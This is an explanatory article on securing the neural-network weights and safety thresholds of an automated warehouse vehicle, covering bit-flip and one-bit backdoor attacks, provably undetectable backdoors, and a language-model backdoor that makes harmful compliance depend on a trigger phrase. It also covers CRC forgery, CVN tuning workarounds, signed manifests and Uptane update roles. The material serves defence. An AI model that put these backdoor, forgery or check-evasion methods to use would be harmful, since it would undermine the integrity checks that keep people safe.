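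### Damage that shows at once

The attacker in the sign-flip study can write to the stored weights but has no training images. In the simpler version, the attacker can't run the network either. The method picks large weights near the start of the network, where an error affects every later calculation. A second version runs the network once on random input to improve the choice.

Two flips with the simpler version cut the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's score on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0%. It kept repeating the same sentence instead of solving the problems. The drop is too large to be chance, even on such a small test. After 27 random flips in the same part of the network, the model still scored 70%. Other models needed more flips, such as 14 for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

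The results for object detectors are more relevant to vehicles. Galil and colleagues scored Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. One flip reduced its score from 0.38 to 0.01, and a second reduced it to zero. YOLOv8-seg fell from 0.33 to 0.05 after one flip. In one photograph of a dog, an altered Mask R-CNN still traced the animal's outline but gave it the wrong label, while an altered YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail. A warehouse vehicle with the first kind of error could outline a person correctly but label them a pallet, and so fail to brake.

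If a language model damaged in this way repeats itself, anyone who reads its first answer will notice. The damage is less obvious in a vehicle, because in an empty aisle a working detector and one that can no longer detect people both report that nobody is there. The damage shows at once only if something tests the detector or somebody steps in front of it.

Protecting only the few weights that matter most reduces the damage from some attacks, but it is not enough. The researchers tested this defense against an older bit-flip attack on ResNet-50, which has about as many weights as the example detector. Without protection, the attack removed 94% of the network's accuracy on average. Protecting about 250 weights reduced the loss to 39%, and protecting 1% of them reduced it to 1.3%. The paper reports that 1% protection "nullifies the attack on every model we tried", but in its results the small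 network MobileNet-V2 still lost 44%. The method also selects only the weights whose change would wreck the network, so an attacker who wants the network to keep working would choose others.

### A hidden trigger that leaves accuracy intact

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern in an image. The network behaves normally on all other inputs.

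*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that flipping one bit in a network's weights can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attack, OneFlip, was tested on networks with 32-bit weights and four image datasets. On average, it reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6% of images containing the trigger.

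One of the networks recognised German traffic signs with 90.85% accuracy. After the bit flip, its accuracy fell by 0.16 percentage points, or about 19 of the roughly 12,000 test images. When the trigger was added to the images, the altered network classified 99.35% of them as the sign the attacker had chosen. It chose that sign for about 3% of images without the trigger, and the unaltered network chose it for about 5% of images with the trigger. Someone testing the altered network on ordinary images would have little reason to suspect tampering.

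The flipped bit belongs to a weight in the network's last layer. In Li and colleagues' example, the flip changes the weight from 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger strongly activates the one neuron that feeds this weight. Flipping a different bit could instead give 0.875, too small a change to be useful to the attacker, or about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would break the network.

Most weights in these networks are between −1 and 1, so a rule that flags last-layer weights above 1 might catch the 1.5, but it could also flag untampered networks. An attacker who can rewrite several weights could probably spread the effect across them and keep each one in the usual range. Comparing the whole file with an approved copy catches both kinds of tampering without requiring a definition of a suspicious weight.

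Retraining the network afterwards isn't a dependable fix. Li and colleagues trained the traffic-sign network for five more rounds, then let the attacker try neighbouring bits of the same weights. On average, a combination of weight and trigger then worked only about 5% of the time, but the best one still worked 99% of the time.

The example vehicle's 8-bit weights don't rule out a one-bit backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents one, SoleFlip, for quantised networks. A single flip can't change an 8-bit weight by much, but a trigger designed around that weight can magnify the change.

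The OneFlip attacker has to know the weights, have some ordinary images (1,024 in the experiments) and run a program on the same machine as the model. The paper concludes that "the practical risk remains low", but in SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, Qiang Zeng, who led the research, called the risk high if the attacker has moderate resources and knowledge. Zeng pointed out that companies often publish or sell their weights, and that attackers can share a machine with their target in the cloud. On the warehouse vehicle, hostile software from another supplier would already be on the right computer, and the thief in the earlier example who copied the weights would know them.

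*ROBBIN* (2026) points out that earlier attacks assume the attacker can flip any chosen bit and nothing else. On a real device, the same disturbance often flips other bits too, and one stray flip in a sign or exponent can visibly wreck the network. A clean one-bit backdoor is therefore harder to achieve than those attacks suggest. But ROBBIN aims to design attacks around each device's pattern of flips, so this obstacle may not last.

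### Backdoors that no inspection can find

OneFlip changes weights after they have been approved, so comparing them with the approved copy exposes the change. The maker has a harder problem if it bought the detector from an outside company and the first copy it received already had a backdoor, because it then has no clean copy to compare against. The maker might hope that experts could find the backdoor by studying the weights.

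Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor in a trained network can be undetectable. In their setting, the attacker is the company that trains the network. The company delivers a network that performs well, but keeps a secret key that lets it change the network's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

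Their first result applies to any network. The trainer adds a component that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in fine details of the input and changes the network's answer if it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original, so testing more images won't help the buyer detect the change. This guarantee holds only if the buyer can run the network but not look inside it.

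The second result holds even if the buyer can read every weight and all the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network. One, which uses random Fourier features, computes many values of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input and g and b are random and stay fixed during training. It then takes a sum of these values, weighted by learned weights, and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum.

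A dishonest trainer chooses each g so that it looks random, but g·k, for a secret pattern k, is always very close to a half, one and a half, two and a half and so on. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, so each cosine changes sign, their total changes sign, and yes becomes no. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers chosen at the start and runs the training itself correctly.

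An inspector could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe no efficient method exists, because such a method would also solve lattice problems that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades. The proof for the other kind of network, which has a single hidden layer, depends on a different problem that researchers also believe is hard. If either belief is wrong, the corresponding guarantee no longer holds.

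The result undermines the idea that a buyer can certify a stranger's weights as clean by studying them. Integrity checks still work if the trainer is honest and somebody alters the weights later, because comparing them with the originals reveals the change.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second construction with two ordinary scientific programming libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between the clean and backdoored networks. The work shows that the construction needs no special tools, but it is weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because a better test might find a difference and most of the results come from an approximate version of the hidden pattern.

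Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the 2022 design can efficiently find misleading inputs even stronger than those the key provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, and it works in networks with many layers. It lets the trainer make two very different inputs look almost identical to the network. However much computing power an inspector has, their chance of telling a backdoored network from a clean one is barely better than guessing. The backdoor requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that meet strict mathematical conditions. A warehouse detector would not normally be built this way.

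*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tests the networks closest to those in everyday use. The researchers planted backdoors in already trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detection tools did only slightly better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

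However, their proof shows only that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored network from a clean one to which the researchers have added random noise. A cautious buyer could reject both as unusual. The backdoor also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, which a buyer who knew the original figure might notice. The buyer in their scenario has only the delivered network, whereas a vehicle maker that trained its own has the original for comparison.

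Backdoors planted through poisoned training data are easier to recover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the attacker's hidden rule enters training only through the labels on examples, it can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. The training process had to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. In the earlier case of the yellow vest, engineers with enough pictures of missed people could work out what the detector was ignoring, but they would have to collect those pictures first, perhaps after an accident. The proof doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

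Defenders can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to each input, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. It also suggests having the buyer supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them honestly. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that provably weaken or remove some backdoors without access to the weights. These methods work only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, which a task such as detecting a person in a picture may not have.

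### The same miss rate from two different changes

Suppose the engineers test the approved detector on pictures of people about 3 metres away. The "person" scores form a bell curve with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold of 0.60 is two standard deviations below the mean, so the detector misses 2.3% of the people. (A real score can't exceed 1, but only the lower end of the curve matters here.)

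If someone raises the threshold to 0.70, it is only one standard deviation below the mean score, and the detector misses 15.9%. If someone leaves the threshold at 0.60 but alters the weights so that the mean score drops to 0.70, the gap is again one standard deviation and the detector again misses 15.9%. The danger to a person in the aisle is the same, but a check on the threshold catches only the first change.

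Missing someone in one frame does not cause a collision, because the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. But misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because someone whose dark coat produces a low score in one frame will probably get a low score in the next.

The table adds two cases. In one, the maker has retrained the detector properly and people now score 0.90 on average. In the other, an attacker has planted a trigger that lowers a person's average score to 0.30. The standard deviation is 0.10 in every case, and the permitted range for the threshold is still 0.50 to 0.65.

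| Weights | Threshold | Mean score | People missed | Result of the range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.3% | Passes, correctly |
| Approved | 0.70 | 0.80 | 15.9% | Fails, correctly |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.70 | 15.9% | Passes, wrongly |
| Retrained and approved | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.3% | Fails, wrongly |
| Hidden trigger, ordinary person | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.3% | Passes |
| Hidden trigger, person with the trigger | 0.60 | 0.30 | 99.9% | Passes, wrongly |

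A threshold of 0.70 is dangerous with the old weights and correct with the retrained ones, so no fixed range can be right for both. The 6 metres in the stopping-distance formula also holds only for the weights the engineers used when they measured it. Altered weights can shorten that distance without changing any setting in the formula.

The maker should therefore approve the 0.60 threshold for only one set of weights and record the test that justified the pair. It should also bind the threshold and weights together in one signed manifest, so that the vehicle rejects either without the other.

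## Recording the approved values with checksums, signatures and manifests

A vehicle can check its parameters and thresholds only if someone has recorded the approved values in a form that an attacker can't change undetected. Carmakers and factories have done this for hand-set values for more than twenty years, mostly with checksums. Their experience shows how much a checksum can catch and how people get around it.

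### Calibration verification numbers in cars

A car's engine computer holds tables of hand-set numbers, such as how much fuel to inject at each engine speed. Some owners have these numbers rewritten to get more power or to let the car run without its exhaust filter. Majewski's *Emission Tampering* cites a 2020 US Environmental Protection Agency study that found tampering in about 15% of diesel pickups originally sold with exhaust-cleaning equipment.

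Inspectors read two items from the engine computer to detect changes to its program. The calibration ID is the manufacturer's name for the program, and the calibration verification number (CVN) is a code that the computer calculates from the program itself. A modified program therefore produces a different CVN even if its calibration ID stays the same. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair, which runs the state's Smog Check, explains both items in *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications*.

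The agency planned to start failing cars on this basis in July 2020, but moved the date to July 2021, as it announced in *Illegal Software Modifications Detected During Smog Check Inspections*. If a car fails, its owner has to restore approved software before it can pass. According to SEMA News' *California Smog Inspectors to Check for Illegally Tuned Vehicles*, the agency had been collecting these numbers from inspected cars since 2015.

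The check catches people who leave modified software in the car, and it can also reveal outdated software. According to the car-tuning site tuningblog, German inspectors began checking CVNs more closely after the diesel emissions scandal to see whether owners had installed the required updates.

There are at least three ways around it:

- The owner can remove the modified software before the inspection. The staff of a car magazine did this with their Ford Fiesta at the California state line after a race elsewhere, and EngineLabs' *California To Check For ECU Tunes (Here's the Workaround)* notes that the car would then have passed.
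- A tuning shop can adjust the altered data until the original CVN comes out again. tuningblog describes this "CVN fix" as routine for professionals, but possible only on some engine computers. Majewski considers California's version of the CVN very hard to manipulate and some other jurisdictions' versions easy.
- The engine computer calculates its own CVN, so a modified program could skip the calculation and send the number the inspector expects.

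California has an extra check for heavy trucks that may expose some false answers. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 2196.3*, a truck also fails if its diagnostic data don't fit the pattern of similar trucks. A cheat would then have to fake a set of plausible readings as well as the CVN. An owner who thinks the result is wrong can dispute it before an official referee (California Air Resources Board, *Referee Referral*).

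Occasional inspections suit pollution, which does its harm over years, but they may come too late for a warehouse vehicle, which could hit someone on the day its threshold is altered.

### PROFIsafe parameter checks in factories

PROFIsafe is a protocol for messages between a factory's safety controller and devices such as emergency stops, motor drives and laser scanners. By 2016 factories had installed more than 5 million PROFIsafe devices, according to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016). Some are on automated vehicles and communicate by radio.

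A laser scanner may hold tens of kilobytes of settings, such as the shape of the area in which it must detect people. PROFIsafe protects them as follows:

1. An engineer sets up and tests the scanner with its maker's software.
2. The software calculates a CRC over all the settings, and the engineer copies it into the controller's configuration.
3. When the scanner starts up, the controller sends it this CRC, and the scanner compares it with its own settings.
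4. If the two don't match, the scanner requests the approved settings from a server on the network.

A technician can therefore replace a broken scanner without setting up the new one by hand. The new scanner has no settings, so it detects the mismatch and fetches the settings it needs. The comparison also detects damaged memory, a scanner brought over from another machine, and a change made at the scanner but not in the controller. A second CRC covers the protocol's own parameters, such as the device's address and how long it may wait for the next message.

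PROFIsafe handles random errors well. International standards allow one dangerous failure per 10 million hours for a safety function at the level PROFIsafe supports. A 32-bit CRC on each message keeps PROFIsafe's own share below one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Those figures apply only to accidental errors, because an attacker on the network can recalculate a CRC. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International relies on other defences against such attackers, requiring PROFIsafe networks to sit inside closed zones behind firewalls and encrypted links. Its more recent *PROFINET Security* describes security functions for the underlying network, including one that similarly isolates a group of machines.

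The server that stores the settings can be an ordinary industrial computer. An attacker who controls that server but can't reach the controller, which holds the approved CRC, might still be able to change the settings unnoticed, because a CRC is too weak to guarantee that tampering is detected.

### Why a CRC does not stop a deliberate change

A 32-bit CRC misses about one in 4.3 billion (2³²) random changes, and it always detects changes confined to 32 consecutive bits. If someone changes the warehouse vehicle's four-byte threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 and alters nothing else, the CRC will therefore change.

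An attacker who alters a file can always restore its approved 32-bit CRC by editing four more bytes. A CRC is the remainder of a kind of division in which nothing carries from one digit to the next, so flipping a given bit of the file changes the same bits of the CRC whatever the other bits are. With the rest of the file fixed, each of the 4.3 billion possible settings of any four adjacent bytes gives a different CRC. There are also 4.3 billion possible CRCs, so exactly one setting gives the approved one, and a program can calculate it without trial and error.

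Four bytes hold only four of the 25 million weights in the detector's file, so an attacker could probably alter other weights to do damage and use these four to make the CRC match.

After this correction, the altered file has the approved CRC, so storing that CRC in read-only memory, encrypting it or signing it doesn't expose the tampering. Starting the calculation from a secret number doesn't help either, because the same four-byte correction works for every starting number.

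Unlike a CRC, a cryptographic digest has no shortcut for forging a matching file. To match a given SHA-256 digest, an attacker would have to try about 10⁷⁷ files, more than any computer could ever try. The maker should therefore sign digests and use CRCs only to detect accidental corruption.

| | Checksum (CRC) | MAC | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create a valid code | Anyone | Anyone with the secret key | Only the holder of the private key |
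| Who must keep a secret | Nobody | The maker and the vehicle | The maker |
| What the vehicle must protect | Nothing helps against a deliberate change | The key, from reading and replacement | The public key, from replacement |
| What a thief can do after reading all the data in one vehicle | Forge codes for any vehicle | Forge codes for every vehicle with the same key | Forge nothing |
| Suitable use in the warehouse vehicle | Catching errors in transmission or storage | Protecting values the vehicle writes itself, such as a correction for wheel wear | Approving a release |

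### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A software maker can sign a program as a single file, but a neural network usually comes as several files, some of them very large. If the maker signs each one separately, an attacker can combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every signature will still be valid. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format that avoids this problem. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it puts one signature on the whole collection:

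1. A tool computes a digest of every file. It can split very large files into pieces and process them in parallel. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the available hash functions.
2. The tool writes a manifest that pairs each file's name with its digest. The layout is fixed, so the same files always give the same manifest.
3. The maker signs the manifest once.
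4. The tool saves the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the network's own files unchanged.
5. The recipient checks who signed, verifies the signature, recomputes the digests and accepts the network only if they all match.

In step 5, the recipient has to decide in advance whose signature to accept, because an attacker can sign a bad detector with their own key and produce a mathematically valid signature.

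OMS lets the maker sign with a certificate from its own internal authority, a self-signed certificate or a plain key pair. The maker can also sign without a permanent key through Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for only minutes, that links a temporary key to that account. This avoids having to guard a private key for years, but anyone who takes over the account can sign. A plain key pair or company certificate is simpler for a warehouse vehicle that may be offline, because the vehicle only has to store one public key or certificate.

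The project released version 1.0 of its software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Contributors include Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Intel and Red Hat. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

A signature protects only the customers who check it, and NVIDIA does not report how many do. The company also tells users to download the public certificate from the same NVIDIA catalogue service as the model, so an intruder who controlled the service might be able to replace both. A vehicle maker should confirm the certificate through another channel and keep its own copy.

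The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from many of the same companies, recommends OMS. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three levels of signing:

- At the first level, a signature ties the files to whoever made them.
- At the second, signatures also link each network to the networks and data it came from.
- At the third, the signed record includes details such as test results, which a program can compare with the recipient's own rules. A warehouse could, for example, refuse any detector that misses more than 3% of people in a specified test.

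The guidance advises recipients to check a signature straight after downloading the files and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory.

### Signing the file that the vehicle runs

NVIDIA's instructions use DashCamNet, a network for dashboard cameras, as their example. The signed file is in ONNX, a general format for exchanging networks. A vehicle maker would usually compile this file for its own chip, which produces a new file that NVIDIA's signature doesn't cover.

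The warehouse detector has the same problem even though its maker trained it. Training produces a 100-megabyte file of 32-bit weights. Quantisation shrinks it to 25 megabytes, and a compiler then produces a program and a weight file for the vehicle's chip. The vehicle never loads the original file, so signing only that file protects nothing in the vehicle. The maker has to sign the compiled program as well as the weight file, because the program may contain the quantisation scales, as Gongye and Fei found.

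The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells producers to sign every derived version of a network, including quantised ones. The maker of the warehouse vehicle should also test the version it will install, because rounding the weights to 8 bits shifts the scores slightly. If a person 6 metres away scores 0.57 instead of 0.60, the vehicle will brake later than it did in tests of the original network. The engineers should choose the threshold and measure the miss rate with the compiled network, preferably on the vehicle's own chip.

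The compiled files also need a signed record linking them to the original. It contains the original's digest, the compiler version and settings, the sample images used to choose the quantisation scales, and the digests of the compiled files. A second team can use this record to repeat the conversion on a separate computer. If both teams get the same digests, an intruder could have altered the conversion only by tampering with both computers in the same way.

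Converting the same network twice can give different results even without tampering, because some compilers time several versions of the code on the chip and keep the fastest, and that choice can vary from run to run. To avoid this, the maker can save the compiler's choices and reuse them. Otherwise it can compare the two converted networks' scores on test images, but this is weaker evidence because a hidden trigger leaves scores on ordinary images almost unchanged.

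Some systems compile the network on the device when it first starts, so each vehicle runs a file that the manufacturer hasn't tested or signed. It's safer for the manufacturer to compile a version in advance for each type of chip. If that isn't practical, each vehicle can record a digest of its compiled file and protect the digest with a key in its hardware. That would reveal later changes to the file, but not tampering during compilation.

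In an Internet-Draft, Sharif proposes one chain of signed records that runs from the training data through quantisation and deployment to each output. Sharif argues that existing tools cover these stages separately. The draft is an individual's proposal, not an adopted standard.

### A manifest for the warehouse vehicle

The manifest below covers the vehicle's main values. The digests are invented and shortened; a real SHA-256 digest has 64 characters.

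```
RELEASE 9, WAREHOUSE VEHICLE

Files
  detector.program   7be1...04c9   network structure, scales, biases
  detector.weights   c52a...91f0   25 million 8-bit weights
  labels.txt         08d4...e77b   0 = person, 1 = pallet
  prepare.cfg        a9f3...5d12   normalisation constants
  camera.cfg         3e60...b8aa   10 frames per second

Fixed values
  "person" threshold                 0.60
  frames needed before braking       1
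  overlap threshold                  50%
  braking deceleration               2 m/s²
  longest drive without a new frame  0.5 s

Value the site may choose
  top speed                          0.5 to 3 m/s

Origin of the detector
  trained network    f117...2c3e   32-bit weights
  conversion record  64bd...a015   compiler, settings, sample images

Test
  March test images  d08c...7f46   2.3% of people missed at 0.60

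Signatures required
  maker's test engineer
  maker's release manager
  site safety manager
```

Changing even one character of the manifest invalidates all of its signatures. The manifest binds the threshold to the weights, and its release number helps the vehicle reject older releases.

The manifest shows the thresholds as plain numbers so that signers can read them. Nobody can tell from a digest that a threshold has gone from 0.60 to 0.90. OMS lists only files, so a maker using it would put these numbers in a settings file, and the signing tool should display that file's contents.

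The manifest records an approved range for the top speed, rather than a single value, because the site may change it. If the manifest fixed the speed at 3 m/s, the vehicle would reject a legitimate reduction to 2 m/s. The site signs its chosen speed in a separate file, which should include the manifest's digest so that nobody can reuse the setting with another release.

The vehicle must also reject files that are not on the list. Many programs read an optional local settings file after the main one, and its values override the earlier ones. An attacker could add such a file with a threshold of 0.90, and every listed file would still match its digest.

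The operator-link key is missing from the manifest on purpose, because it is secret and should be different in every vehicle.

### What a valid signature does not show

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier of this kind and tested it against their own backdoor attack. They attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The model looks up learned values in a large table as it reads. The researchers changed 0.019% of the parameters, all in the connections between this table and the rest of the model. On one set of harmful requests, the altered model complied 47.8% of the time when the request contained a trigger phrase and 0.9% of the time when it didn't.

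The verifier checks the model against a signed manifest that lists the digest of every file, including any part that the publisher distributes separately. It rejects missing, extra and altered files. In the test, it accepted the original model, rejected the altered one, and identified exactly the six groups of weights that the attack had changed.

A digest comparison was almost certain to pass that test, so the more useful result is about coverage. The attack changed the small set of connections between the table and the main network but left both of those parts untouched. A check of both parts would therefore have missed it unless it also covered the connections. The warehouse maker could make the same mistake by signing the weight file but not the quantisation scales.

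Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. It also can't detect an intruder in the systems that build or sign the model, or a change made after the check. Their attack assumes that someone can alter the files and sign them again, for instance on a malicious download site. A recipient who accepts any valid signature would load that copy, but one who accepts only the original publisher's key would reject it.

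On the warehouse vehicle, the signature would still be valid if the detector had learned from poisoned training data to ignore people in yellow vests. A signed test result is more informative, but it is only the signer's claim. The site could ask for the test images and repeat the test, though that wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger.

The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a network's performance or robustness, but it also writes that the control that producers gain by signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. That claim is much too strong, because if a maker signed a detector without testing it properly, the signature would be good evidence against the maker.

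### Protecting the keys and requiring two signers

Anyone who copies the maker's private key can approve any threshold for the whole fleet, so the key shouldn't be an ordinary file on the build server. A hardware device can store the key and create signatures on request without releasing it. The OpenSSF signing tool, documented in *model-signing 1.1.1*, works with devices that support PKCS #11, a standard interface to such hardware.

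The maker also has to plan for losing a key. If the vehicle's fixed memory contains only one public key and the matching private key is destroyed, the vehicle can never accept another release. The maker can store a second public key in the vehicle from the start and keep the matching private key locked away offline. Test versions should be signed with a separate key that customers' vehicles don't accept, because more people need access to it.

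In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted their code while the company was building its network-management software, and the company's normal process then signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI nevertheless cites the attack as an example of what happens when signing keys leak. It also describes short-lived certificates as an emerging alternative to permanent keys, but neither these certificates nor key-storage hardware would have prevented the SolarWinds attack.

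How much protection the two-person rule gives depends on how the maker enforces it. The maker can set up the key-storage hardware to sign only after both people have approved, but the vehicle then receives a single signature and can't check whether the maker followed the rule. It is safer to give each person a separate key and have the vehicle require both signatures. OMS keeps signatures in separate files, so a maker could supply several for the same release.

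A second signature adds little if both people copy the same digest from the same computer. If malware on the build server has replaced the detector, both will sign the replacement. In the warehouse example, the test engineer should compute the digests from the files in the vehicle that passed the tests, and the release manager should compute them from the files about to ship to customers. If someone swapped a file between testing and release, the two sets of digests won't match.

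An insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing the model at both points. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so that signature alone can't reveal an earlier change.

Both signers should see a list, in words and numbers, of what has changed since the last release. An entry such as "Person threshold: 0.60 to 0.90" would prompt questions that a new digest would not. The site safety manager's signature is also important because the site has its own risk assessment and less reason than the maker to accept "fewer needless stops" as a convenient explanation for a change.

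Two-person signing can delay the fix for a dangerous flaw if one signer is unavailable. The maker can authorise three people and have the vehicle accept signatures from any two of them, with the site's signature still required. The maker should not let one person hold two keys for emergencies, because that person could then give the maker's approval for a release without a second signer.

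## Authorising and delivering a change

A valid signature shows who approved a file, but not that the file is the newest version or is meant for the vehicle receiving it. An attacker who can't forge a signature can still do harm by controlling which genuine files reach the vehicle, and when.

### What an attacker can do with genuine files

The simplest attack is a rollback to an old release. Version counters prevent this. Each release carries a number, and the vehicle stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any release with a lower one. It must keep that number where an attacker can't reset it.

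An attacker can also withhold updates, either by blocking the connection or by answering every request with an old but genuine reply that no update is available. A counter that rejects older releases doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't send one. If the signed reply has an expiry date, the vehicle can detect that it has expired, but only if the vehicle's clock is right. Uptane, a standard for updating the software in road vehicles, advises against using GPS as a secure clock because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals.

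An expiry date also helps in the earlier example of the vehicle stored for six months, because the manifest for the flawed release 7 would have expired. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, the list of update threats discussed earlier, is from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It recommends different ways to check expiry, depending on the attacker. If the attacker is on the network, the device can show the user the expiry date and ask for confirmation. If the user might be the attacker, the device should get the time from an online service instead.

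An attacker can also deliver a genuine file to the wrong type of device if both types trust the same signer. A program compiled for a different chip will usually fail at once, but weights may not. Suppose the maker also builds a forklift with the same detector design and a camera mounted 2 metres higher. The forklift's weight file has the right size and loads on the pallet vehicle without an error, but it was trained on images of people seen from above. The manifest should therefore name the vehicle model and camera position as well as the chip.

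Finally, an attacker can mix files from different releases. In TUF, a general software update framework that Uptane builds on, a mix-and-match attack tricks a device into using a combination of signed records that never existed together.

### Weights from release 8, threshold from release 7

Suppose release 7 contains the detector from the earlier calculation, which misses 2.3% of people 3 metres away at a threshold of 0.60. For release 8, the maker retrains it, and people's average score falls from 0.80 to 0.70, but the spread stays the same. The engineers lower the threshold to 0.50 and again measure a miss rate of 2.3%.

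If the maker signs the weights and the threshold separately, a vehicle may install the new weights but never receive the new threshold, perhaps because an attacker has blocked it.

| Weights | Threshold | People missed | Tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 7 | 0.60 (release 7) | 2.3% | Yes |
| Release 8 | 0.50 (release 8) | 2.3% | Yes |
| Release 8 | 0.60 (release 7) | 15.9% | No |
| Release 7 | 0.50 (release 8) | 0.1% | No |

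The vehicle in the third row misses about seven times as many people as it should, yet it passes every check. Both signatures are valid, and the threshold is within its permitted range of 0.50 to 0.65. Neither file is older than the one it replaced, so a separate version counter for each file detects no rollback. The opposite mixture, in the last row, misses fewer people but would cause more needless stops.

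A quick test drive probably wouldn't reveal the problem. If the new weights score a person in the aisle 0.10 lower and the score rises steadily as the vehicle approaches, the score reaches 0.60 at about 4.7 metres instead of 6. The vehicle would still stop in time for a colleague in plain view. The additional people it missed would be those who already score low, such as someone in a dark coat.

The single manifest described earlier prevents this mixture, because the vehicle would refuse the new weights without their threshold.

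### How Uptane delivers an update

A car contains many electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that run functions such as braking and steering. Uptane, a set of rules for updating ECUs, divides the authority to update them so that an attacker who breaks into one of the carmaker's servers doesn't gain all of it. Companies such as HERE Technologies and Airbiquity sell systems based on Uptane.

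The carmaker runs two servers. The image repository holds the approved files and signed lists of their digests. People manage it and keep its most important keys offline. The director repository chooses which of those files each vehicle should install. It is automated and signs fresh instructions for each vehicle, so most of its keys have to be online.

Both repositories have four signing roles, and no two roles should share a key:

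| Role | What it signs | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline, with 5 of 8 administrators signing |
| Targets | The names, sizes and digests of files | Image repository: offline, with 3 of 4 keys. Director: one online key |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the Targets lists belong together | Usually online |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | Usually online; the director's signed record expires after about a day |

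The carmaker can also let a supplier sign files for its own ECUs. An update then goes as follows:

1. Each ECU signs a version report that names the software it has installed. The primary ECU, which communicates with the servers, combines the reports and sends them to the director.
2. The director checks the signatures, consults its records and works out which files the vehicle needs and whether they are compatible.
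3. The director signs an instruction that lists those files and their digests.
4. The primary ECU checks the time, then downloads the signed records from both repositories. It accepts a file only if the two agree on details such as its digest, the hardware it is for and its release counter. This is full verification.
5. The primary ECU downloads the files and passes them to the other ECUs, which make their own checks before installing them.
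6. The ECUs report what they have now installed.

Some ECUs are too slow for full verification and check only the director's Targets signature, which is called partial verification. These ECUs have no secure way to replace a stolen key over the air. A computer that can run a neural network should be fast enough for full verification, but a small brake controller that stores the 2 m/s² deceleration might not be.

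The version reports let the carmaker notice a vehicle that still has release 7 after being told to install release 8. Uptane recommends letting the director's automated programs add records to its database but not change or delete them, so that an intruder who takes over those programs can't erase the history. Someone who controls an ECU's key can still send false version reports.

If the carmaker needs to go back to old software, for instance because a retrained detector performs worse than its predecessor, it can use its offline keys to approve the old file again under a higher release counter. Never raising the counters would avoid this work, but it would also let an intruder in the director install any old release.

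### What each stolen key allows

| Stolen key | What the attacker gains | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Director's online keys | Can choose harmful mixtures of genuine files. Can install malicious software on partial-verification ECUs, given access to the vehicle's internal network | Full-verification ECUs accept only files that the image repository has approved, and release counters block old ones |
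| A supplier's keys | Can approve malicious files for that supplier's ECUs | Must also get the files into the image repository and have the director choose them |
| Image repository's Targets keys | Can approve malicious files for any ECU | The director must choose the same files |
| Image repository's Snapshot and Timestamp keys | Little on their own, but could help to hide new files | Cannot approve a file |
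| Root keys of one repository | Can replace all its other keys | The other repository's keys |
| One ECU's key | Can send false version reports for that ECU | The carmaker may notice an odd installation history |
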